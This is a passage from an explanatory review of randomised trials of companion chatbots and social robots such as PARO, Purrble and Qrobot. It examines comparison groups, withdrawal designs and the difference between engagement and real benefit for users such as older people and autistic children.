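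When the chatbot had personal information about the user, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and were doing slightly better at the follow-up, by 0.05. Both measures rose in this one comparison, but personalised advice was no better for people than a chat about hobbies. Because everyone in the trial had a conversation, it can't show whether both kinds helped compared with none.

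### Assigned use and chosen use

The month-long trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI has appeared in two versions with different headlines. It randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, each pairing a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

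*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text chatbots, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. It also reported slightly more loneliness among people assigned personal topics. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. Its main finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they were assigned.

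The revision is more reliable because the original claim about voice depended on how much people used the chatbot. Participants chose that themselves, so the claim did not rest fully on random assignment. The remaining findings are partly a null result and partly an association. With about 327 people for each kind of chatbot, a comparison between two kinds has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 SD, so the trial could have missed small effects of voice but probably not large ones.

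The trial randomly assigned people to use voice or text, but it did not assign how long they spent with the chatbot. The link it found between heavy use and worse outcomes is therefore no stronger as evidence of cause than a survey would be. To test whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use. Guingrich and Graziano did something close to this by assigning people ten minutes a day or none. They found no significant effect, but ten minutes is far below the 80 minutes a day that Character.AI has reported.

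### Why the results disagree

Set side by side, the trials conflict less than their titles do.

| Trial | Compared with | When measured | Difference in wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one chat | A limited bot | Straight after | Loneliness fell 0.50 SD more |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | A daily survey | Straight after each chat | Less lonely, without build-up |
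| Li and colleagues | Journaling | Two weeks | None detected in loneliness |
| Li and colleagues | Texting a person | Two weeks | Chatbot users lonelier |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Three weeks | None detected in social health |
| Cachia and colleagues | A waiting list | Six weeks | Small gains, but not in depression or anxiety |
| Kirk and colleagues | A colder chatbot | Four weeks | None detected |
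| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot | Over three weeks | 0.20 SD less satisfied with social life |
| Luettgau and colleagues | A chat about hobbies | Two to three weeks | None detected |
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of the chatbot | Four weeks | None detected |

Much of the disagreement about loneliness comes from when the studies measured it. De Freitas and colleagues asked people just after a pleasant conversation how lonely they felt at that moment. Li's team asked about loneliness after two weeks of daily use. The results can both be right, because a chat can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely a person generally is. The mood ratings from Li's trial and the before-chat ratings from the week-long companion trial support this explanation.

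The choice of comparison group can change how well the same chatbot appears to work. De Freitas and colleagues' companion looked better when compared with a bot that could only do sums and grammar than with a general assistant. Sam did about as well as a one-sentence journal and worse than a classmate. A waiting list is the easiest comparison to beat, since people on it get neither an activity nor a reason to expect improvement. These comparisons are all valid, but for different questions. For a student who would otherwise sit alone, the fairest comparison may be doing nothing, whereas a university deciding whether to buy a chatbot or pair up its new students should care about the comparison with a classmate.

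Comparing two chatbots is a demanding test in a different way, because it can't detect benefits that both provide. If putting feelings into words helps, for example, it helps users of the warm and cold chatbots alike, and the trial finds no difference. Kirk, Luettgau and Fang's null results show that features which make a chatbot more appealing, or its advice more persuasive, need not make people better off, but they leave open whether using a chatbot helps at all.

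The purpose of the product may matter too. A companion mainly offers its own company, while Sunnie suggests things to do after the conversation, some of which involve other people. Students used Flourish for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, so it would score much lower than Character.AI on the usual engagement metrics, yet there is better evidence that its benefits outlast the chat. However, the Flourish trial also had the comparison group that was easiest to outperform, and its authors had a stake in the result, so it is not yet clear how much of the advantage comes from the product's design. An independent trial could assign students to Flourish, a companion like Sam or a daily journal, and measure all three groups in the same way.

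## Trials of social robots with the robot present

A social robot is a machine that interacts with people through speech, gaze, movement or touch. Some hold conversations, as RoBoHoN did in the Osaka study, while others are furry robotic animals that respond to stroking. Researchers have tested them mostly on older people, especially those with dementia, and on autistic children. The usual aim is to comfort older people and to help autistic children rehearse social skills such as eye contact and taking turns. A robot behaves predictably and can repeat an exercise as often as needed, and the theory is that children can then use these skills with people.

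Many autistic people enjoy robots, and some behave more sociably with a robot than with their peers or parents. But *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) reports that the effects in early studies tended to fade with repeated sessions, and that few researchers used a suitable control group. *Robots for Autism Therapy* (Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati) covers 304 studies published up to 2024 and still describes the evidence for lasting, general benefits as limited.

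### A robotic seal and the same seal switched off

PARO is a robot that looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn. It moves its flippers, opens its eyes and makes seal noises in response to the person holding it. It costs about £5,000. Some care homes use it where visits from real animals would be impractical.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested PARO on 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomised whole homes because residents of the same home might otherwise have come across each other's seals. In nine homes, residents spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. In ten others, residents had the same sessions with PARO's robotic features disabled, which made it a plush toy. The other nine homes continued usual care. Australia's National Health and Medical Research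 Council paid for the trial, and PARO's inventor lent five of the robots.

Research assistants filmed residents before and during the sessions, and coders timed how long each person looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure or agitation. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about agitation. The table shows the differences after ten weeks.

| Outcome | PARO against the switched-off seal | PARO against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
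| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 SD more | – | – |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 SD more | – | – |
| Pleasure | None detected | 0.20 SD more | None detected |
| Neutral expression | None detected | 0.18 SD less | 0.20 SD less |
| Agitation on video | None detected | 0.12 SD less | None detected |
| Agitation rated by staff | None detected | None detected | None detected |

PARO was clearly more engaging than the toy, a switched-off version of the same seal, but it had no detectable advantage in mood or agitation. Without the toy as a comparison, Moyle and colleagues would have found a modest benefit from PARO without knowing how much of it depended on the electronics. They suggest that a soft toy is an adequate substitute where money is short. However, the toy's estimated effects on pleasure and agitation were smaller than PARO's, and the trial doesn't rule out a small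 advantage for the robot.

In the first week, PARO led the toy by 13.8 points for looking and 5.5 points for pleasure. By week ten, it still led by 12.3 points for looking, but its lead for pleasure had shrunk to 1.2 points and could have been due to chance. Someone who measured only engagement, by how much residents looked at PARO, would have missed most of this decline.

Coders also recorded when residents used the seal to engage with other people, which was the trial's closest test of whether PARO brings people together. Residents rarely did this with either version, and those in the PARO group did it less over the ten weeks. But the sessions were designed for one person at a time, so there was often nobody else to engage with.

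Of the two measures of agitation, the video covers the minutes around a session, while the staff questionnaire covers the previous fortnight, which included an hour and a half with PARO. Only the video showed an improvement over usual care. But the researchers had questionnaire results for only about half of the residents, and the estimates tended to favour PARO, so a wider benefit remains possible. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the videos no longer showed an advantage for PARO.

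*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested whether more frequent sessions help more, randomly assigning six homes to one or three sessions a week for a month. Assigning the amount of use avoids the self-selection that undermines most associations between use and outcomes. Caregivers reported significantly less burden with three sessions, but the difference in the 85 residents' symptoms fell just short of significance. The trial had no group without PARO.

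### Robot-assisted therapy for autistic children

The European Commission funded the DREAM project to develop robot-assisted therapy for autism. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's two randomised trials. Both targeted imitation, turn-taking and joint attention, which means sharing a focus with someone else, for example by following their gaze.

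The first trial involved 69 children with an average age of 4.4, who had 12 clinic sessions, two a week. Some had standard therapy, while the others worked with a robot under a human therapist's supervision. The trial's registration, Veeva's *The efficacy of robot enhanced therapy for children with autism spectrum disorders*, describes standard therapy as structured activities in which a therapist reinforces helpful behaviour. The trial therefore compared two ways of delivering therapy, both involving a human therapist.

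Children in the robot group were more engaged than those in standard therapy. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) describes this as more smiling and eye contact, and Byford adds in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that they seemed less likely to lose interest. But the two groups had equivalent clinical outcomes, so the extra engagement didn't produce a detectable extra gain in skills.

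Enthusiasm for the robot might improve results over a longer period, since a child who looks forward to the robot may stick with therapy that another child would abandon. Twelve sessions are too few to find out. The trial was also small enough to miss a moderate advantage for either therapy. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a comparison within a group of 69 has a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation either way, although adjusting for children's starting scores would narrow it.

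In the second trial, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions using simpler equipment suited to schools or homes. Outcomes again matched those of standard treatment, which is useful if the portable version is cheaper or saves therapists time. But The Star reports that neither trial had an untreated group. Young children develop quickly, so without that comparison the results don't show how much either kind of therapy added to ordinary development.

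The Star also mentions that children in the second trial imitated better with a robot than with a human. This is encouraging if practice with a robot helps children interact with people later, but parents want their child to be able to copy and respond to people, and the children did worse at that.

Some trials have been more favourable. *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) describes one in which children in a robot programme improved more in communication and social interaction than both a control group and children who had a comparable programme with a human therapist.

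### Robot pets and Purrble

Cheaper robots have produced some of the best results. Bradwell's *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* reports a trial in eight care homes in Cornwall. The researchers gave a robot cat and a robot dog to each of four randomly chosen homes and let staff decide how to use them. The other four homes provided their usual care. Over four months, staff ratings of residents' psychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety, depression and apathy, fell in the homes with robots and rose in the others. Staff in the robot homes also found these symptoms less disruptive to their work. Ratings of communication and challenging behaviour did not differ significantly.

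Unlike the PARO videos, these ratings describe how residents were doing in general, so they are closer to a measure of benefit. But the staff who made them knew which homes had robots and had been using the robots themselves. The trial ran from January to May 2020, when the pandemic reached British care homes. Of the 83 residents, 20 died before the follow-up, 15 of them in the robot homes, which made the two groups less comparable. With only four homes on each side, one home that coped badly with lockdown could have shifted the result. The analysis compared individual residents without accounting for which home they lived in, which makes the finding look more certain than it is.

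Bradwell also describes an earlier trial that compared the same pets with human company. Of 160 older hospital patients, half had a robot pet for their whole stay and half had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. Patients with the pets had less delirium, less loneliness and fewer falls, though no less depression. This is good evidence of practical benefit because falls and delirium are health outcomes, not ratings of how much someone likes a toy. However, the trial compared a pet that was always present with short visits, and an ordinary plush cat might have worked as well.

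Purrble is a small plush creature for people who are upset. It has a simulated heartbeat that starts frantic and settles into a purr as the user strokes it. *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* (2026) reports a trial with 153 young people, aged about 20 on average, who had thoughts of harming themselves. Everyone made a safety plan, which lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and sources of support. Half were then randomly assigned a Purrble, and the rest went on a waiting list for one.

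After 13 weeks, the Purrble group reported less difficulty managing their emotions. About 29% had improved by more than measurement error would explain, compared with 14% of the others. The Purrble group was also less depressed, by 2.6 points on a 27-point scale, and slightly less anxious. The trial detected no effect on self-harm.

These gains are worthwhile, and they extend over several weeks of people's lives, not just the minutes spent stroking the robot. The control group also received real support. But participants rated themselves and knew whether they had a Purrble, and nobody received an ordinary soft toy as a control comparable to the switched-off seal. Because the Purrble group kept the robot throughout, the trial also can't show whether they became better at calming themselves or had a good tool for it, though this may hardly matter for someone who can keep the robot.

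Some participants said they felt guilty about not engaging with their Purrble. The researchers told them that there was no right way to use it and that they could switch it off. A company watching its usage figures would have little reason to give that advice, because a session prompted by guilt counts the same in those figures as one that calms someone down.

### ElliQ and LOVOT

Evidence for two better-known companion robots comes from studies without a comparison group. ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot that encourages older people to stay active and in touch with others. *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024) reports a survey of its users in which 56% said their connections with other people had increased. Large majorities of those who replied said ElliQ reduced their loneliness and improved their quality of life. The manufacturer,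 Intuition Robotics, led the study, working with 15 government organisations. New York State helped users pay to rent the robot.

Demaitre writes that the study had "randomized controls", but Elizabeth Broadbent, one of its co-authors, calls a randomised trial the next step for ElliQ and defends observational work in the meantime. The survey includes questions about relationships with people, which many product surveys don't. But users have to guess how lonely they would have been without ElliQ, and those who disliked the robot may not have replied.

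In Singapore, 105 older people and 66 children with high support needs spent 12 weeks with LOVOT, a robot that responds to people with movement and sound. The charity AWWA and the Singapore University of Social Sciences ran the pilot with Temasek Foundation, which funds healthcare pilots. The foundation's announcement, *First-of-its-kind Singapore study*, reports that the older people were happier and had a better quality of life, and that the children improved in mobility and readiness for school. Carers described shorter meltdowns and better attention in class.

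Those outcomes are worth having, but the announcement gives only changes among people who had LOVOT. Children can become more mobile and readier for school in 12 weeks without a robot, and these children were attending an early intervention centre whose staff were working towards those goals. The announcement also lists greater "technology acceptance" among the older people's improvements, although that is closer to engagement than to benefit.

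### More eye contact and fewer correct answers

A robot can also hold people's attention at the expense of the task it is meant to help with. In *Exploring task and social engagement in companion social robots* (Ravandi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), 58 engineering students in Turkey played a memory game beside Furhat, a robot with an expressive face. They had to remember which cells of a grid had lit up. After each of three blocks of eight rounds, Furhat told some students how many answers they had got right, asked others how they were feeling, and did both with the rest.

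Students who heard only about feelings looked at the robot more than students who heard only about their performance, but were much less accurate. In the last two blocks, they made eye contact in just under two of every eight rounds, compared with fewer than one for the performance group.

| Furhat's comments | Accuracy before any block comments | Accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 67.6% | 77.2% |
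| Feelings | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 71.0% | 73.9% |

The 14.7-point gap between the performance and feelings groups was statistically significant, but the group that heard both did not differ significantly from either. A designer who chose among the three versions by eye contact, one of the signs of engagement in the DREAM trials, would choose the version with the worst scores.

The obvious explanation is that emotional comments distracted the students, but the data allow others. Students looked at Furhat in 26% of the rounds they lost and 16% of the rounds they won, so doing badly may have caused some of the eye contact. The feelings group also wasn't given information about its scores, which might have helped students improve. With about 20 students in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. Whatever the reason, eye contact was higher where students did worse, so it was not a good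 measure of success in this game.

No one in this experiment took the memory test without Furhat present, so the higher scores in the performance group could reflect better memory or just better concentration while the robot was keeping count.

### Testing a skill away from the robot

A child's score in a session with a robot depends on both the child's skill with people and what the robot's presence adds through clear prompts, familiar routines and its own appeal. Suppose a child responds to four out of ten attempts to get their attention before a programme begins, and to seven out of ten at the end, with the robot in the room. The child could have learned something that will help at school, or the robot's presence could account for the whole increase, in which case the child will go back to four when the robot is put away.

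This matters little for a product meant to give comfort, since a calmer afternoon with PARO is a benefit even if the entire effect is r. But the case for a practice partner depends on s, and measuring s requires testing users with another person and without the robot.

Scassellati and colleagues ran such a test. They lent an early version of Jibo, a tabletop robot that turns to look at people, to the families of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12. For half an hour a day over a month, each child played games with the robot and a parent or other caregiver. A researcher tested the child's joint attention during ordinary play, with no robot involved, on four occasions. Nine children had usable results:

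| When the researcher tested joint attention | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.9 |
| The day it arrived | 15.7 |
| The last day with the robot | 20.9 |
| 30 days after it left | 18.2 |

Scores rose by 5.2 points during the month with the robot, after not rising at all in the month before. This is evidence of transfer, because the children were responding to a person. A month after the robot left, however, only about half of the gain remained, and with nine children, the remaining gain could have been chance. Usage data would not have predicted this decline. Sessions averaged 27 minutes at the start of the month and 25 at the end, and caregivers' ratings of how easily the child engaged stayed level.

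It is less clear that the robot caused the gain. The study had no control group, and Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the robot's contribution from that of the games. The caregiver also took part, and half an hour of structured play with a parent every day might help a child even without a robot. The children may also have got used to the test.

Controlled trials with measurements away from the robot have had mixed results. One divided 73 children among a social-skills therapy, the same therapy with a robot, and their usual treatment. Physician's Weekly reports that parents' and teachers' ratings of social skills did not differ significantly between the groups straight after treatment. But the review *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* reports that the robot group improved most in social communication, so the conclusion depends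 on which results one considers. In a much smaller trial, 20 children either had four ten-minute robot sessions or went on a waiting list. According to *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions*, the differences in joint attention were small and not significant, whether researchers tested it within the sessions or outside them. Forty minutes of practice may be too little to improve joint attention.

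Even a good test away from the robot doesn't show whether families should keep it once a child has made progress. Scassellati and colleagues took the robot away from all the children in their study at the same point. Keeping it might have preserved the children's gains, or it might have given them less reason to practise with people. To find out, researchers have to choose at random which children keep the robot, as Meng and colleagues did in their home trial.

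## Randomised withdrawal and the home robot trial

Most trials of chatbots and robots recruit people who don't have the product and give it to some of them. In randomised withdrawal, researchers start with existing users, randomly assign them to keep or lose the product, and compare the two groups. The design suits consumer products because many people already have them at home. It comes from drug research, where statisticians and doctors have argued over its faults for decades.

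### Taking a drug away to see whether it works

Angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, comes and goes, so a patient who feels better on a new drug might have improved anyway. An ordinary trial would account for this by giving half of the patients a placebo, possibly for months. In *A clinical trial design avoiding undue placebo treatment* (1975), Amery and Dony proposed a way to shorten that period. Every patient first takes the drug openly for a fixed time. Those who seem to improve then take either the drug or a placebo, without knowing which. If the improvement was only a placebo effect, both groups should do equally well from then on. In a trial of an angina drug, the groups fared differently, and the results showed that the drug had a strong effect of its own.

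The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts such trials as evidence for approving a drug. FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Approval of Human Drugs* (2019) treats them as a form of enrichment, which means selecting participants in whom an effect will be easier to detect. The trials can be very small. One that FDA describes had 28 patients already taking nifedipine for angina caused by spasms in the arteries. Five of the 15 patients who switched to a placebo had to leave early, compared with none of the 13 who stayed on the drug. Another had 55 people who had taken sodium oxybate for 7 to 44 months to prevent cataplexy, a sudden loss of muscle control. The median number of attacks rose by 21 among those who switched to a placebo for two weeks, but didn't change among those who stayed on the drug.

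### What the comparison estimates

For someone who already has a product, there are three outcomes to consider:

- K is how they will be doing if they keep it.
- R is how they will be doing if they lose it now.
- N is how they would have been doing if they had never had it.

The product's benefit, as defined at the start, is K − N. Randomised withdrawal estimates the average of K − R among current users. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

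K − N = (K − R) + (R − N)

The last term, R − N, is the effect that remains after the product is withdrawn. If nothing remains, R equals N and a withdrawal trial measures the benefit directly. This is a reasonable assumption for a drug that suppresses a symptom and soon leaves the body, but a bad one for anything meant to teach. If a robot gives children a lasting skill, those who lose the robot will do as well as those who keep it, so K − R is zero. K − R is also zero if the robot teaches nothing, so a withdrawal trial can't distinguish a robot that teaches perfectly from one that doesn't teach at all.

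The estimate also applies only to people who were still using the product when the trial began. In *Methodological considerations for analyzing enriched enrolment randomized withdrawal trials*, Lehert (2026) analysed 36 drug trials of this kind, most of them on pain. On average, about 62% of patients who started on the drug went on to the randomised phase. In its guidance on control groups, FDA warns that effects in such trials may be larger than in an unselected population, because people who didn't respond to the drug or couldn't tolerate it have already left. A withdrawal trial of Talkie would likewise leave out most people who have ever tried it.

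A trial can miss early harm in the same way. In the CAST trial of heart drugs, described earlier, the deaths before randomisation were hard to interpret because nobody was taking a placebo yet. A follow-up trial, CAST II, included a placebo group from the beginning. According to the FDA, it showed that the drug was already killing patients during the first phase, and a trial that began with the survivors would have missed those deaths.

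Antidepressant research is also missing N. Many patients who recover on an antidepressant and then stop taking it become depressed again. *Methodological Flaws, Conflicts of Interest, and Scientific Fallacies* points out that nobody knows how many of them would have relapsed if they had recovered without the drug.

### Carryover and rebound

Carryover is an effect that continues after people stop a treatment. *A review of clinical trial designs used to detect a disease-modifying effect* (McGhee, Ritchie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Parkinson's trial that stopped the drug selegiline for four to eight weeks to clear its temporary effects. This was too short because selegiline permanently disables an enzyme, and the brain needs about 40 days to replace even half of it. Patients who had stopped the drug were therefore still partly under its influence, which makes R look too much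 like K.

Small trials often give every participant both treatments in turn, so that people serve as their own controls. *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* notes that this works only if the outcome isn't sensitive to learning. That rules out the design for a teaching product, which is meant to produce carryover. A child who learns to read faces in the first half of a trial will still have that skill in the second.

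Rebound is a reaction to stopping that leaves people temporarily worse off than if they had never started. A patient who has become tolerant of a drug may get worse after stopping it, even though it was no longer helping. The FDA warns that a trial would then wrongly credit the drug with a continuing benefit, and it recommends reducing the dose slowly. *Aripiprazole in the Maintenance Treatment of Bipolar Disorder* makes this objection to a trial that seemed to show that aripiprazole prevents relapse. Stopping such drugs abruptly can itself provoke a relapse, so the placebo group might have done worse even if the drug had no preventive effect.

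Rebound doesn't always happen. *Trajectories of relapse in randomized placebo-controlled trials of treatment discontinuation* found that patients who relapsed after stopping antidepressants followed much the same course as those who relapsed while still taking them. With a robot, rebound would be a child's distress at losing it, which would make keeping the robot look calming. Repeated measurements help because this distress should fade within weeks.

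### Blinding and the ethics of removal

Drug researchers can hide which patients have been taken off the treatment. *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* uses data from the ANTLER trial, which recruited 478 people who had taken antidepressants for more than two years. Some kept taking their antidepressants as before, while the others received gradually smaller doses until, after eight weeks, they were taking only a placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was in which group.

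Both a five-year-old and a parent will notice when there is no robot in the home. For trials without a placebo, the FDA advises that outcomes be judged by someone who doesn't know which group each participant is in. A stranger could judge a child's behaviour during play this way, but a parent's questionnaire is answered by someone who knows whether the family has a robot.

In medicine, the design became popular partly for ethical reasons. *Facilitating Expedited Drug Approval* describes its use in children with arthritis, for whom long periods on placebo became hard to justify once an effective drug existed. In the first such trial of etanercept, all the children began on the drug. Those who improved then either continued or switched to a placebo, and a child whose symptoms returned could go back on the drug, which kept time without treatment short.

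The argument is weaker for a consumer robot. Taking one away carries little medical risk, but a child may be attached to it, as the closure of Moxie showed, and may not understand why it has gone. However, researchers can't assume the robot was helping the child. If it was keeping the child from other people, the child would be better off in the group that loses it.

### Eight weeks with and without Qrobot

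*Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised withdrawal trial with autistic children in China who already had a home robot. Most of the figures below come from a longer paper on the same trial, the one that proposed the four classes of outcome. The robot, Qrobot, sits on a desk and looks like the penguin mascot of QQ, Tencent's messaging service. It talks, turns its head and responds to touch. The children used it for conversation, stories, quizzes and exercises in naming the feelings of people in pictures.

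The 40 children were between 5 and 9 years old and had used Qrobot for no more than three months. The researchers set that limit so children would know the robot but be less likely to depend on it. After a first round of tests, they randomly assigned 20 families to carry on as usual and 20 to store the robot out of the child's sight and reach. They warned parents that the child might be disappointed, and let families pause if the distress lasted. Families could have the robot back after eight weeks.

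A parent or grandparent filled in questionnaires about the child's anxiety, social motivation (the drive to seek, maintain and enjoy social contact) and empathy. The children answered their own questionnaire about anxiety and depression. They also took a version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which they judged what people were thinking or feeling from pictures showing only the area around the eyes. The researchers repeated all of these measures after four and eight weeks. At the end, the children who still had the robot rated how easy it was to use. Final-round results were available for 37 children, 19 who kept the robot and 18 who had it taken away.

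| Measure | Better score | Kept the robot: start → end | Lost the robot: start → end | Difference at the end (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usability, rated by the child (0–100) | Higher | Not measured → 98.2 | Not measured | – |
| Anxiety, rated by the guardian | Lower | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 | −0.92 |
| Anxiety and depression, rated by the child | Lower | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 | −2.30 |
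| Social motivation, rated by the guardian | Higher | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 | −1.75 |
| Emotion reading, tested (0–28) | Higher | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 | −1.08 |
| Empathy, rated by the guardian | Higher | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 | −0.90 |

A negative d means that the children who kept the robot had the lower score, which is better for anxiety but worse for the three social outcomes. All five differences were statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The gap in social motivation is very large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 96% of the children who lost the robot scored higher than the average child who kept it.

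The interviews with guardians fit the scores. One boy who kept the robot used to cry and scream for more than half an hour when upset, but now calmed down in about twenty minutes. Another retreated to a corner with it when guests came. A third could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

Among the children who lost the robot, one boy began bringing his mother picture books in about the third week and asking her to read. He also started trying to join other children at the playground. When one girl's mother had a headache, the girl covered her with a blanket and told her to rest. Several children asked for the robot or seemed disappointed at first, but the guardians described no lasting distress.

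### The "comfort trap"

The researchers suggest that the calming effect and the social downside could have the same cause. A robot is predictable, always available and undemanding, all of which may reduce a child's anxiety. Other people interrupt, misunderstand and want things in return, and a child learns to cope with this by practising. If the robot is always there, the child may have less reason to practise. The researchers call this hypothesis the "comfort trap".

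A comfort trap would be a kind of displacement that depends less on how long the child uses the robot than on whether the robot removes the child's reason for seeking people out. Twenty minutes of use a day could be enough, if the child would otherwise have gone to a parent for comfort during that time.

The researchers present the idea as an interpretation, since they didn't measure how the children spent their time or how well they tolerated uncertainty. The trade-off they found is also between group averages. To support the hypothesis more directly, they would need to show that the children the robot calmed most also sought out people less, and then rule out other reasons for the link.

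Many autistic children suffer from anxiety, and the researchers regard the calming effect as clinically meaningful in its own right. A parent might reasonably accept their child being somewhat less sociable for a month in exchange for shorter meltdowns.

### How well the result holds up

The most obvious problem is that the same guardian rated anxiety, social motivation and empathy, and knew whether the robot was still in the house. A parent who has just put away a robot may watch for signs that the child is turning to people. The interviews could have encouraged this. According to the guide in *Beyond Usability*, researchers asked guardians for examples of the child starting conversations, greeting relatives or comforting someone. The first interviews took place at week four, before the guardians filled in their final questionnaires.

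Parents may well believe that a gadget keeps a child calm but also keeps the child away from people, and that belief would produce the observed pattern. A general belief that the robot was good or bad would not, because it should have made anxiety and social motivation both look better or both look worse.

The emotion-reading test is the researchers' best evidence that guardians' expectations don't explain the whole result. The children took it themselves, researchers scored it, and it also favoured the group without the robot, by 1.08 SD. Both groups took the test three times, so practice alone can't explain why only one improved. However, a tester who knows a child's group can still encourage some children more than others, which is why the FDA recommends blinded assessors. The test also differs from everyday social life. A child can get better at labelling pictures of eyes without comforting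 a crying sister, as the boy with the robot showed.

Despite random assignment, the children who lost the robot had been diagnosed with autism for an average of 21 months, compared with 15 months for those who kept it. Those extra months may have included more therapy, which could have made the children readier to turn to people. The researchers adjusted for time since diagnosis and for age, and the results barely changed. Adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences, but in a randomised trial those arise by chance, and they would have to be extreme to produce a gap of 1.75 SD.

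The effects are large enough to call for caution. The earlier chatbot trials found differences in wellbeing of 0.5 SD at most. With 37 children, a difference must reach about 0.67 SD to be statistically significant, so a trial this small can only detect large effects and will tend to exaggerate those it detects. This exaggeration could account for much of the empathy result, whose confidence interval runs from −1.57 to −0.22. It explains the social motivation result poorly, because even the weak end of that interval is −0.99. Either losing the robot had a very large effect, or something other than chance inflated the scores.

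The scores of the families who kept the robot are puzzling. Both groups had Qrobot at the first assessment, and these families just kept it. Yet their children's own anxiety scores fell by more than a third in eight weeks, mostly in the first four, and their social motivation scores fell by nearly 5 points. Perhaps the robot's effects were still building up, since some of the children may not have had it for long. But then the children who lost it should have become more anxious, and their anxiety hardly changed. Either the robot had done little for anxiety before the trial started, or its effect lasted after it was removed.

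The changes in empathy scores also varied surprisingly little within each group. The researchers estimate that the two groups' changes differed by 8.5 points, with an interval from 7.3 to 9.7. With 37 children, an interval that narrow implies a standard deviation of only about 2 points within each group. But the questionnaire's reported reliability (0.81, where 1 would mean no random error) implies that error alone should give the changes a standard deviation of nearly 4. The variation could be this low because guardians remembered and repeated their earlier answers, but the discrepancy is still a good reason for another team to repeat the trial.

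The children's own ratings are the trial's least trustworthy evidence. Researchers read the anxiety questionnaire aloud to 28 of the 40 children, including every five- and six-year-old, and guardians could be in the room. The researchers treat these scores as exploratory and rely mainly on the guardians' ratings of anxiety, which showed a difference less than half as large.

The usability score raises similar doubts. The children's average was 98 out of 100, so they must have chosen the most favourable answer to almost all ten statements, including whether the robot's functions were "well integrated" and whether they would need a technical person's help. Few five-year-olds have a considered view on either point. The children probably gave high scores because they liked Qrobot or wanted to please the adult who was asking.

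Usability is also the only numerical measure of engagement in the trial. Qrobot keeps no usage logs, so the researchers asked guardians how often the children used it. Sixteen of the 19 guardians in the group that kept the robot reported daily or almost daily use. Without hours of use, nobody can check whether the children who used Qrobot most had the worst social scores. The trial shows that a product can be popular while its users do worse on some outcomes than people without it, but not how those outcomes vary with engagement.

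The two accounts of the trial differ slightly. Meng and colleagues report in *Beyond Usability* that 44 children enrolled and 40 finished, 19 with the robot and 21 without. In the longer paper, 40 enrolled and 37 finished. *Beyond Usability* also gives the final social motivation score without the robot as 37.2, not the longer paper's 41.2, which would reduce the difference from 1.75 SD to about 1.3. For the social motivation scale, it cites a questionnaire about athletes' motivation that has the same initials, probably by mistake, which makes the scale harder to check. These problems do not reverse the result, but they make the exact figures less dependable.

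Finally, other things changed at home when the children lost the robot. Eleven of the 18 guardians in that group said they had started doing more with their children, such as reading together or playing outdoors. Nine reported more time with tablets or television. Extra attention from a parent could improve a child's social motivation with or without a robot in the house. The researchers accept this as an alternative explanation, but argue that it is also part of what they set out to study, because a robot changes how a whole family spends its time. That is fair if the question is what happens when a family puts its robot away, but less helpful to a parent who wants to know whether the robot was doing harm.

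### Lasting skill or relief from displacement

Suppose the social results are entirely real. They would still be compatible with at least three accounts of what Qrobot did:

- The robot taught the children something useful, but they preferred its company while it was there. Once it left, they used what they had learned with people.
- The robot taught them nothing and kept them away from people. Removing it let them return to normal.
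- The robot made no difference either way. Parents felt sorry for a child who had lost a favourite toy and made up for it with attention.

The three accounts would lead to different advice. If the first is right, a family should borrow a Qrobot for a few months and then give it back. If the second is right, it shouldn't get one. If the third is right, it can keep the robot and read more bedtime stories. The trial can't show which account is right because it estimated K and R but included no group of children who had never had a robot, so N is unknown.

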